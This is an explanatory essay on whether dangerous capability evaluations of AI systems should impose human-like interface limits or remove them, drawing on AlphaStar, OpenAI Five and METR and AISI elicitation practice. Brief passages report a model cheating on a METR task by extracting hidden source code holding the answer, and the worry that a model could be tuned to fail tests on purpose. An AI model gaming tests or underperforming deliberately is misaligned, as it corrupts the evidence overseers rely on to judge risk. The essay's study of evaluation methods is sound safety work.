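# Should Dangerous Capability Evaluations Impose or Remove Human-Like Interface Limits?

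## What an evaluation interface is and which limits it can set

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them too. The practice is only a few years old. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for such tests, traces it to a scheme for evaluating extreme risks by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. Mary Phuong and colleagues then turned that scheme into working tests of a model's ability to hack, spread copies of itself, and reason about itself.

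*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how an AI system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful act, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer acts on the result, for instance by holding back the release. The procedure implicitly assumes that if the evaluators cannot get the model to do the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Most of the dispute about interfaces is about that assumption, because the set-up can also cause a model to fail.

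Evaluation results can affect how a company develops and releases a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that several large companies have published safety frameworks that name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Companies use evaluations to determine whether a model has reached those capabilities. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level to mean that the model, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and planned to open its most advanced hacking abilities only to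 a group of testers at first. Because the definition includes tools and access, the finding depends partly on the interface.

### The model and what stands around it

A model on its own takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are word fragments. A model can answer an exam question this way, but it can't break into a network, so the tester puts a program around it, called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold passes the model an observation ("the scan found four machines"), runs the command the model writes in reply, returns the output, and repeats this until something stops the loop. A tool is anything the model can call during this loop, such as a command line or a web browser. The model and scaffold together make an agent. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the formula common among programmers,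 "Agent = Model + Harness", and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, likewise describes testing an agent as testing the two working together.

The evaluation interface includes the scaffold and everything else between the model and the task: observations, permitted actions, tools, time and budget. S(M, I) denotes the score of model M under interface I. The score depends on both, though headline figures are usually reported with only M specified.

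Suppose a tester hides a password file on a simulated office network and asks M to fetch it. Each command counts as one action. M's usual route takes about 60 commands: a dozen to list the machines, thirty or so to read configuration files, and the rest to try the logins found in them. Interface I₂₀ stops every run after 20 commands, and M fails all ten runs, so S(M, I₂₀) = 0. Interface I₂₀₀ differs only in allowing 200 commands. With it, the same model fetches the file in eight runs out of ten, so S(M, I₂₀₀) = 0.8.

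The ranking of models can change too. A second model, N, might only try a short list of common passwords, which works in two runs out of ten, always within the first 20 commands. N beats M 0.2 to 0 under I₂₀ but loses 0.2 to 0.8 under I₂₀₀.

Success and failure also differ as evidence. Eight successes establish that M can do the task with 200 commands, but ten failures at 20 commands establish only that M cannot do it in 20. Concluding that M cannot do the task at all requires assuming that a larger budget would not help. AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the same point about token budgets, noting that if the score is still rising when the test stops, the reported figure is a lower bound. In a hypothetical case from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross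 a threshold in a risk assessment.

### The limits one by one

The simplest limits are on quantity. An action budget caps how many moves, commands or tool calls a system may make in one attempt, while a token budget caps how much text the model may read and write. Only the token budget limits how much the model can reason between moves. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's set of unfamiliar puzzle games, only an input that affects the game counts as an action, so the reasoning before it doesn't count. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a token budget that counted input, output and reasoning. Since a scaffold typically sends the session's history back to the model at every turn, a long session can use millions of tokens even if each command is short. Testers also set their limits in different units. In a joint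 study by AISI and Irregular, a company that also runs cyber evaluations, AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns.

Latency, the delay between an observation and the action that answers it, matters wherever the environment keeps changing while the model computes. *VideoGameBench* (2025) tested models on real-time video games and found that the game had often changed so much by the time a model returned its action that the action no longer fitted. A "Lite" version of the benchmark therefore pauses the game while the model computes. *Orak* (2025) compared play with and without such a pause on a StarCraft game. At the easy level, all three models got perfect scores with the pause, but only one did without it. The models, now long outdated, took on average between 20 and 99 seconds per step. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) uses a compromise called a Token Clock, which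 converts each token the model generates into game time at a fixed rate, so deliberation uses up game time but server speed has no effect. Designers of hacking tests face the same choice, since an attacker can take as long as it needs in a simulated network with no defenders, but not in one whose administrator changes the passwords every hour.

An interface also determines what the system can see. A person playing an ARC-AGI-3 game looks at a coloured board. A model may get the same board as a picture or as 4,096 cells written out as text, and the two are not equally easy to work with. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a contest entry that gives its model a rendered image, a text grid and a tool for zooming in on regions, and lets the model choose among them as needed. In a cyber test, the corresponding choice might be between screenshots of one window at a time and the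 full text of every log file.

Tools, scaffold and memory are hard to separate because the scaffold supplies the other two. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access among the tools a tester might grant. It also mentions more elaborate scaffolds in which several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Without a command line, the model in the password example could describe the attack but not carry it out. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long session eventually fills it. The scaffold may then drop the oldest messages, in which case the model may retry at command 150 a login that already failed at command 30. Alternatively, the scaffold may replace the earlier part of the session with a summary, which is called context compaction. McFadyen and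 colleagues chose compaction and set it to start once the running text passed 130,000 tokens.

Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow and what to tell the model about each. If a model has a chance p of success on each of k independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds one time in twenty therefore has a 64% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts. Extra attempts are much more useful if someone can recognise the successful one. A password can be checked immediately, but a fault in a laboratory procedure may not show for weeks. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers within a single run and varied the feedback it received. In one condition they told the model only that its answer had been saved, and in the other they told it whether the answer was right.

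The last item is safeguards, meaning the refusals, filters and monitoring that restrict a deployed model. Testers often switch them off because a model can score zero either by refusing a task or by being unable to do it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for testing. It reasons that ordinary safety training hides capabilities that even actors with few resources could reach through jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) or a little further training. Reports should state whether safeguards were on when a result was obtained. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network, in every completed run. The models' cyber safeguards were disabled, and AISI warned that the results do not describe performance with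 safeguards on, as in public deployment.

### Why testers set limits

Testers impose these limits for quite different reasons, and it is easy to mistake one reason for another.

Some restrictions copy a human limit. The standard example is a cap on how fast a StarCraft program may click, which imitates the slowness of human hands. Another would be a rule that shows the system one screen at a time.

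Other restrictions save the tester money, including token caps, which human hackers don't face. AISI explains that caps on turns, tokens, time or spending keep tests affordable and comparable. On its suite of short cyber tasks, AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, which it says "artificially lowers success rates". It accepts this because without the cap the models succeed so often that it could no longer calculate time horizons, the length of task that a model can manage.

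Other restrictions take away something humans have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why one of the company's models did so badly at the puzzle games. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and it also discarded the oldest moves once the record exceeded a fixed length. The model kept brief notes but had to work out the game again each turn. Human players do not face this restriction. A result under such a scaffold may still be of interest, but it does not compare a model with a person on equal terms.

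The same rule can look like one kind of restriction and be another. ARC-AGI-3 stops a model on any level after five times the number of moves that the median human needed. Because the unit is human moves, this looks like a human-like limit. The paper gives cost as the reason: a full evaluation of a frontier model runs to tens of thousands of dollars. In the password example, someone might defend the cap of 20 commands as realistic, on the ground that a real intruder must be quick, when the tester in fact chose it to keep the bill down. The defence might even be right, but it would need evidence about intruders, and the bill supplies none. (A few limits have yet another purpose. Testers cut a cyber range off from the internet so that nothing gets out.)

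### What a score is for

Whether a limit belongs in a test depends on what the tester wants to know, and there are three questions a score may answer.

One question is how the system compares with people. To answer it, the tester needs a human score under an interface as close as possible to the model's, and then measures the difference between the two scores. The absolute level of S(M, I) matters less than whether the interface I places the same limits on the model and on people.

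Another quantity is the most the system can be made to do, which is the maximum of S(M, I) over every interface that anyone could build. Searching for this maximum is called elicitation. No tester can try every interface, so any result is a lower bound on the maximum. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluators need to get close to the maximum when the worry is that a model could cause harm on its own initiative, and that nobody yet knows how to show that they have done so.

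The remaining question is what a given actor could do with the system. The answer is also a maximum, but only over the interfaces that actor can use, so it can never exceed the overall maximum. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can get. McFadyen and colleagues treat scores at high budgets as evidence of what well-resourced actors could achieve, and scores at low budgets as evidence of what people with little money could. In the invented example, M cracks the network eight times in ten for an intruder who can run 200 commands unnoticed. If the defenders will throw the intruder out after 20 commands, the success rate is zero, at least with that scaffold.

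There are four proposals for which limits testers should choose. The first is to impose limits like those a person works under. The second is to remove limits wherever possible and look for the most the model can do. The third is to copy the conditions a real attacker would work under, whether those are tighter or looser than a person's. The fourth is to test under several interfaces and report every score with the settings that produced it.

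## The case for human-like limits: StarCraft and Dota

The case for human-like limits comes mainly from video games, where AI systems have beaten professional players and spectators have argued about whether the matches were fair. Playing a real-time game well takes both good decisions and fast, accurate control, and the final result doesn't show how much each contributed. If a program wins because it can give ten accurate orders in the time its opponent gives three, the win is poor evidence that it makes better decisions. A fair comparison of decisions requires both sides to have roughly equal speed and accuracy of control.

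The best-known of these disputes involves StarCraft II, a game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases in real time. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that simple scripted programs had for years controlled dozens of units individually in combat, which no person can do, but still couldn't win a match against a highly skilled player. Speed without strategy could therefore win fights, but it had never been enough to win whole games at a high level.

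### AlphaStar's first matches

In December 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, played its program AlphaStar against two professional StarCraft players, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). AlphaStar beat each 5–0, although TLO was not playing the army he specialises in. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019.

DeepMind's 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes an interface quite unlike a human player's. A person sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to see another. AlphaStar received a list of units and their properties directly from the game, covering the whole map at once. Enemy units that none of its own units could see stayed hidden, as they do for people. It also gave its orders as data, so it never had to aim a mouse.

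DeepMind argued that none of this had decided the games and that AlphaStar had won by making better decisions. It cited AlphaStar's average of 277 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and its average latency of 350 milliseconds. Five days later, DeepMind updated the post to clarify that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions had sometimes been faster than either player's.

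Those bursts don't show up in the averages, and DeepMind's caps hid them too. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 600 actions per minute over any 5 seconds, 400 over 15 seconds, 320 over 30 seconds and 300 over 60 seconds, values it took from human play. AlphaStar lost any action above these limits.

A cap of r actions per minute over a window of w seconds allows r × w/60 actions in that window. The first cap therefore allows 600 × 5/60 = 50 actions in 5 seconds, and it doesn't restrict when they come. StarCraft II advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, so at one action per step AlphaStar could make all 50 in 2.25 seconds, then wait 2.75 seconds and still average 600 per minute. During the burst its rate would be about 1,333 per minute, more than twice the cap. The longer windows limit how often such bursts can recur (two full ones fit into 15 seconds, three into 30) but not how fast they are. This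 is a serious gap, because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game of StarCraft.

### Why action counts don't settle it

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, studied the recordings to find out whether AlphaStar had won by speed. In the second game against MaNa, the human averaged 270 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 180, and his fastest five seconds ran at 615 to AlphaStar's 495. But MaNa reached his peaks early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of units without giving them orders, perhaps to warm up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game, and most of those actions were precisely timed combat orders.

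Raw counts are misleading in other ways too. A player who holds down a key can issue the same command over a hundred times a second, which registers as more than 6,000 actions per minute. Korzekwa also added pointless clicks to a game against the built-in computer opponent, which raised the average from 50 to 130 actions per minute, but the game went about as well as before.

Korzekwa therefore separated combat from other play in 15 more recordings of professional games. Outside combat, professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 actions per minute. In combat they mostly peaked at 200 to 350, and after excluding repeated clicks and orders to factories, Korzekwa could not confirm that anyone exceeded 450. One player won with a combat peak of only 215. AlphaStar's combat peaks in its wins over MaNa were about 500 or more. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to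 have substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won. MaNa attributed the wins to AlphaStar's control of its units.

These figures are approximate because Korzekwa decided by eye which moments counted as combat. As the arithmetic above shows, a five-second average can also hide a faster burst. Action counts leave out two other advantages. AlphaStar never misclicked, and it spent no actions looking around the map, which human players must do constantly.

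On the day of the announcement, MaNa won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. This one game can't show how much the camera mattered, because the new version had also had only half as much training as the agents that beat MaNa. According to Korzekwa, earlier agents with that amount of training lost 94% of their training games against the ones that beat MaNa. Every version may also have had the weakness MaNa exploited, and he may have needed six games to find it. A commenter on the StarCraft forum post *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) proposed the headline "Raw interface AI goes 10-0, camera interface AI goes 0-1", which leaves out both the training difference and this possibility. DeepMind reported that a camera agent nearly matched one without a camera, but it based this on an internal leaderboard, not on games against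 people.

### The version with tighter limits

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe DeepMind's next version of AlphaStar. They argue that StarCraft's designers made the game for human hands, so removing the limits of those hands changes the game. This AlphaStar saw full details of enemy units only inside a camera view. It had a latency of about 110 milliseconds. It also decided in advance when to look again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could react late to surprises. It could make at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds.

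That cap averages 264 actions per minute, but the number depends on what counts as an action. DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019) explains in a footnote that the game's own counter can register one agent action as up to three, which would put the cap at 792 per minute. Camera moves use up the agent's allowance, though the game's counter does not include them. The agent can also still act in bursts, since 22 actions at one per 45-millisecond step take just under a second. The new cap cut the longest burst from over two seconds to about one, but did not reduce the agent's speed within a burst.

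This version played anonymously on the public European server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. TLO, a member of the team and an author of the paper who had advised on the limits, said that its play felt very fair. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no notion of fairness for such matches is universally accepted.

In *Rethinking of AlphaStar*, Liu (2021) studied 90 recorded games and disagreed with TLO. Liu calls the camera fake because AlphaStar could still see and select its own units anywhere on the map. When playing Protoss, one of the game's three armies, AlphaStar made 182 effective actions per minute to its opponents' 154, and used a smaller share of them to move the camera. Without camera moves, Liu estimates the rates at 124 and 78, a 58% advantage for AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues concede that AlphaStar could select units more flexibly than people can, but say it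 did not seem to exploit this.

Their paper also contains the best evidence on how much speed mattered. They trained separate agents under different action caps, on one map and with one army, and rated each in 11,000 games against a set of test agents.

| Action cap, as a share of the normal one | Rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
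| No cap | 1,392 |

Halving the cap barely weakened the agent. By the paper's rating formula, an agent with a tenth of the normal allowance would still win roughly one game in four against an agent with all of it. Surprisingly, agents with looser caps were also weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have refined their unit control instead of learning varied strategies. The camera had a clearer effect. Agents that had learned only from human games beat a built-in opponent 96% of the time without a camera and 87% with one.

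These agents played other programs, so their ratings don't measure how much speed helped against MaNa. They do make it hard to believe that speed was AlphaStar's only strength. But the limited version's best rating, 6,275 with Protoss, was slightly below the 6,334 that Vinyals and colleagues calculated for TLO, one of the two professionals the earlier version had beaten 5–0. The limits may not fully explain the weaker result, because the two versions also differed in training and in the range of games they played. Most plausibly, AlphaStar played at a very high level without unusual speed, and speed and the wider view helped the earlier version win all ten games against the two professionals.

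### OpenAI Five

OpenAI faced a similar dispute over Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, with each player controlling one "hero". When OpenAI (2018) announced its system, OpenAI Five, it listed the ways the system differed from human players. The system received the game as about 20,000 numbers through the game maker's bot interface. It had access only to information available to people, but received all of it at once, including health and inventories that a person must click to check. It averaged 150 to 170 actions per minute, and its reaction time was about 80 milliseconds, faster than a person's.

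OpenAI's Greg Brockman explained that last figure in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018). The game runs at about 33 milliseconds per frame, and the system looked at every fourth frame. It therefore saw an event 0 to 3 frames late, or 1.5 frames on average. It could respond one frame later, so the average delay was 2.5 × 33 = 82.5 milliseconds.

The following month OpenAI raised the reaction time to 200 milliseconds. It saw no evidence of a change in play and credited the system's strength to teamwork and coordination more than reflexes. Slowing a system down and observing the effect is the right kind of experiment, but OpenAI reported only an impression, without win rates from before and after the change. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the final delay as 167 to 267 milliseconds.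 They compare this with about 250 milliseconds for people in controlled experiments, and expect people to be slower in an actual game. The delay was partly a human-like limit, but it also saved computing power because the game could keep running while the network worked out its next action.

OpenAI also restricted the game to suit its system. Even the final version supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once. A hand-written script decided what the heroes bought. Much of what a professional knows about Dota was therefore useless in these matches, and capping reaction time does not remove the advantage this gave the machine.

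In August 2018 OpenAI Five won two of three games against a team of very strong players. It lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost both its games against professionals at The International, Dota's annual championship. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. Excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

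OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement between the two years to eight times more training compute. Neither quicker reactions nor seeing everything at once can explain it, because the system's delay was around 200 milliseconds in both years and it could already see everything at once when it lost. But these advantages may still have raised its level in both years. Berner and colleagues say they don't believe the differences between what the system and people could see significantly biased the comparison, but they don't report a match against a version without those advantages.

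### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives a more general version of the argument for fair limits. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge and abilities a system has, from performance, what it shows in particular conditions. A person who knows a language well may still garble a sentence when tired. Similarly, a machine that fails a test in a strange, unhuman way may lack the ability being tested, or something superficial may have prevented it from showing that ability. Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which try to tell these cases apart.

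Fairness in this sense can require helping the machine as well as limiting it. A tester who wants to know whether AlphaStar plans better than MaNa should limit AlphaStar's speed, but should also help it past obstacles unrelated to planning. Berner and colleagues gave OpenAI Five game-state data instead of pixels partly because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision. Restoring the private reasoning that the official ARC-AGI-3 scaffold discarded helps a model in the same way.

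The human side of the comparison needs as much care. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of what people can do, a bias Buckner calls "anthropofabulation". For example, critics can fault AlphaStar for repeating a failed plan without checking how often good human players do the same. Evaluators also have to choose which human a limit should copy. In Korzekwa's data, a cap on combat speed could reasonably be 215 actions per minute, because someone won at that speed, or 450, because the fastest professionals may reach it.

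Liu proposes to avoid this problem by making the machine mechanically worse than people. The most demanding version would cap effective actions at 120 per minute and make 15% of the machine's control inaccurate. This would not be species-fair, but it would make a win much easier to interpret, because faster or more accurate control could not explain it.

### Where the argument fails for dangerous capabilities

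Korzekwa cares about fairness because everybody already knows computers are fast, so an AI that wins by speed is less interesting than one that makes better decisions. This is sensible if the aim is to track progress towards human-level judgement, but it doesn't hold for a dangerous capability evaluation. The owner of a network loses the same files whether the intruder was clever or quick. Players set limits because they want a good contest, and an attacker has no such motive.

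The model in the earlier example needs about 60 commands to find a password file. If the defenders would notice the intrusion after ten minutes, a person who needs 30 seconds per command would get caught, because the search would take half an hour. The model, at two seconds per command, would finish in two minutes. A tester who slowed the model to human pace would make a fair comparison with human hackers but would record a failure and badly underestimate the danger. Limiting how much the model can see at once would cause the same error. Reading every log file at once would be an unfair advantage in a contest, but it is part of the threat in an attack. Human-like limits therefore should not be the only condition in a dangerous capability evaluation.

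Human-like limits can still be useful as a second test condition. Suppose a tester runs two models on the same network at full speed and then at human speed, changing nothing else. Both succeed in 80% of runs at full speed. At human speed, one falls to 10% and the other only to 70%. The two models are equally dangerous on this network today, but the first depends on speed and the second mostly on planning.

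That difference helps to predict where else the models would be dangerous and which defences would work. The first model would lose much of its advantage wherever it had to wait for outside events, such as an employee opening an email or a cell culture growing, while the second would keep most of its advantage. Limits on login attempts and automatic disconnection could stop the first model but might only delay the second, and defenders would need to remove the weaknesses that the second model's plan relies on.

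AlphaStar shows that a system's plans depend on its speed, which complicates this method. Liu thinks AlphaStar chose some of its very aggressive tactics only because it could control its units so precisely. If a tester suddenly slows such a system down, its plans may fail even though it could have found a good slower one. The drop in its score would then exaggerate how much its performance depended on speed. The tester should first give the system a chance to adapt, by retraining a game-playing agent under the limit or at least by telling a language model what the limit is.

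As with the 20-command cap, a model that fails under human-like limits may still have the ability, but success under them carries over to looser conditions. A system that can do a task slowly and through one screen could in principle do it without those limits, since it could ignore the extra speed and information. The uncapped AlphaStar agents did worse because their training missed the best way to play. So a model that breaks into a network at human speed is very likely a danger at full speed.

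## The case for removing limits: finding the most a model can do

Although a single success can show that a model is dangerous, claims that a model is safe usually rest on its failure at dangerous tasks. For example, a company that argues its model is safe to release because it can't break into networks has to point to tests in which the model tried and failed.

The case for removing limits is that the interface may have caused a model's failure, as the cap of 20 commands did in the password example. Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, a tester therefore has to look for the interface under which it does best. The more thorough that search is, the more the tester can trust a failure as evidence that the ability is missing.

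### Why every score is a lower bound

Let E be the set of interfaces that some actor could build, including every scaffold the actor could write, every tool it could supply and every budget it could pay for. The most the actor could get out of model M is

C(M) = max S(M, I), taken over all I in E.

A tester tries only some of these interfaces, I₁ to Iₙ, and keeps the best score. The largest number in part of a collection can't exceed the largest number in the whole, so

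max(S(M, I₁), …, S(M, Iₙ)) ≤ C(M).

The gap between a model's measured score and the most it can do is the amount by which the tester has under-elicited it. The gap may be zero, but the tester can't tell how big it is from the scores alone.

In the password example, M scored 0 with a limit of 20 commands and 0.8 with a limit of 200. Suppose a third scaffold, which keeps a list of the logins already tried, would raise the score to 0.95. The scores of 0 and 0.8 are still correct lower bounds on what M can do. If the developer counts 0.5 as dangerous, a tester who stopped at 200 commands can already say that M is dangerous, and the better scaffold wouldn't change that. A tester who stopped at 20 can't say that M is safe, because M might score higher with more commands or a better scaffold.

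Real gaps can be larger than this one. Barnett and Thiergart give an example in a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

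Removing a limit does not always raise the score, as the uncapped AlphaStar agents showed. A tester who removes a limit should therefore also keep the result obtained with the limit in place, and use the higher score.

One complication is chance. A model that succeeds 26% of the time will still fail ten runs in a row about one time in twenty, so ten failures don't show that a model's true success rate is zero, even with the interface used in those runs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, addressed this in its 2024 protocol for evaluating autonomous AI systems. METR advised developers to repeat the tasks until the confidence interval is entirely below the danger threshold, and otherwise to treat the model as above it.

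A success may also not be genuine. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the final measurement depended heavily on how it treated the runs with cheating. Evaluators can treat a score as a lower bound on the ability they want to measure only after checking how the model got it.

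### The cost of missing a danger

A tester can make two mistakes: clearing a dangerous model or holding back a harmless one. Suppose, for illustration, that the first is 100 times as bad as the second, and let p be the probability that a model is dangerous even though it showed no dangerous capability in testing. Releasing it then has an expected loss of 100p, and holding it back has an expected loss of 1 − p, so release is better only if p is below 1/101, or about 1%. A test that leaves a 5% chance of a missed capability isn't good enough to justify release. Nobody knows the real ratio, and for a capability that could do only limited harm, the ratio might be so low that heavy elicitation isn't worth the money.

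METR's protocol gives a reason to think false alarms do fairly little harm. After a model crosses a warning threshold, the developer can often pause and build better tests before taking expensive precautions. METR therefore suggests setting the first thresholds very conservatively. It also warns that a developer allowed to replace a test after a bad result will be under pressure to write one that gives the result it wants.

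The harm from a missed danger also depends on whether the developer can correct the mistake. Suppose someone finds a much better scaffold six months after release. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can test it again and restrict access. Restricting access no longer works if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or a thief has copied them. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, remove its refusals and run it in any scaffold. The set E keeps growing as people publish new methods, so C(M) can rise for years while M stays the same.

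Later improvements could raise a model's score, so the developer adds a safety margin to the best measured score and checks whether the total is below the danger threshold. METR's protocol scored models by time horizon and sorted tasks into levels, with tasks at each level four times as long as those at the level before. On that scale, a margin of one level would turn a measured horizon of 1.7 hours into 6.8 hours. METR wanted the margin to depend on the decision being made. A developer who plans to publish the weights, for example, has to allow for whatever further training outsiders might do.

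Nobody has a good method for choosing the size of the margin, but it probably shouldn't be small. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved models about as much as multiplying their training compute by five to twenty. In 2024 METR offered a deliberately cautious threshold, judging that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. No leading model is still below that threshold. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025, on a later and somewhat different METR measure.

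### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR published guidelines for elicitation alongside the protocol. It wanted testers to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work by others, without doing all of that work themselves. METR favored active elicitation because of stolen weights and inventive users, and also because an outside evaluator may suspect that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in the test. Such an adjustment is harder to get away with if the evaluator is trying to improve the model's performance.

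The tester first gives the model at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. The tester then adds the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason in writing before it acts, run commands and see the output, and handle tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester uses the one that scores highest.

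Next, the tester works on a development set, a set of practice tasks. The tester reads the failed runs, finds the most important causes of failure and tries to remove them. The final score comes from a separate test set, so the tester can't raise it by tuning the scaffold to the scored tasks.

Most of the method lies in deciding which failures to believe. METR sorts them into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
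|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The scaffold cuts off part of the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Leave it as a failure, after an honest attempt to cure it on the development set |
| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to cure it on the development set and leave what remains |

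A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks, while the easy fix for a trade-off helps with the task at hand but might do harm on other tasks. For instance, telling the model to check less would help it finish long tasks but cause mistakes on short ones.

Many of the failures METR calls spurious are caused by the interface. Examples include token or time limits set wrongly, websites that block visitors who behave like bots, and busy servers that keep the model waiting until what it was working on has expired. By this standard, M's failure at 20 commands would be spurious if the tester meant to allow enough commands for the task but set the cap too low.

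Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, because a model that refuses to write an attack may also be unable to write it. Rerunning the task with a version that doesn't refuse takes more work but shows whether the model can do it. Counting the failure as a success makes sense mainly because of the asymmetry described above. When the tester can't rerun the task, METR would rather overestimate the model's ability than underestimate it.

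There is always another prompt or tool to try, so METR sets a stopping rule. Testers may stop once they have fixed all spurious failures on the development set and have either dealt with every major type of failure or dealt with the five biggest causes and found that new ones keep appearing. They must then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. METR concedes that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings a large gain within a week. Testers don't have to rule this out, but they must state that no known approach would predictably do it.

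Stopping here is reasonable, but the result then shows only what competent people could get from the model with methods known at the time, not C(M) over every possible interface. It also becomes less reliable as those methods improve. METR suggested checking the declaration afterwards by having another team try to beat the score. It admitted that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

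### How practice has changed

METR has kept much of this method. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the 2026 version. Staff try a new model on a small development set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix spurious failures. They then run it six times on each task in a larger test set, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and check for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks. The description doesn't include METR training the model, which was the first step in 2024. A likely reason is that developers now train their models to use tools before METR sees them.

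Models' capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In June 2026 it ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

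METR has responded by relying more on what developers tell it. It based its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 primarily on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR's own tests, run over ten business days, only complemented this evidence. Since late 2025, METR has also been planning regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models. A developer knows things about its model that no outsider could find in ten days, so its information can partly make up for a short search. But METR then has to trust a company with an interest in the result. Anthropic could also review and edit the Mythos 5.1 summary before METR signed off on it.

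AISI has put more effort into making elicitation consistent. Under its protocol, researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, fix the worst failures and record which attempts helped and which didn't. It has also changed its view of token budgets. AISI says caps used to do little harm because models soon got stuck and wasted most of the extra tokens, but that this stopped being true of the best models in cyber tests from November 2025.

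METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, whereas McFadyen and colleagues at AISI gave all the models in their main experiment the same simple scaffold and did not try to get the most out of each. Their choice avoids a problem with elicitation, since unequal effort makes comparisons between models unreliable. Starace (2026) notes in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that METR's original time-horizon study spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models and did less for the others. If one model scores 0.6 after three weeks of work and another scores 0.5 after three days, the scores alone don't show which is more capable.

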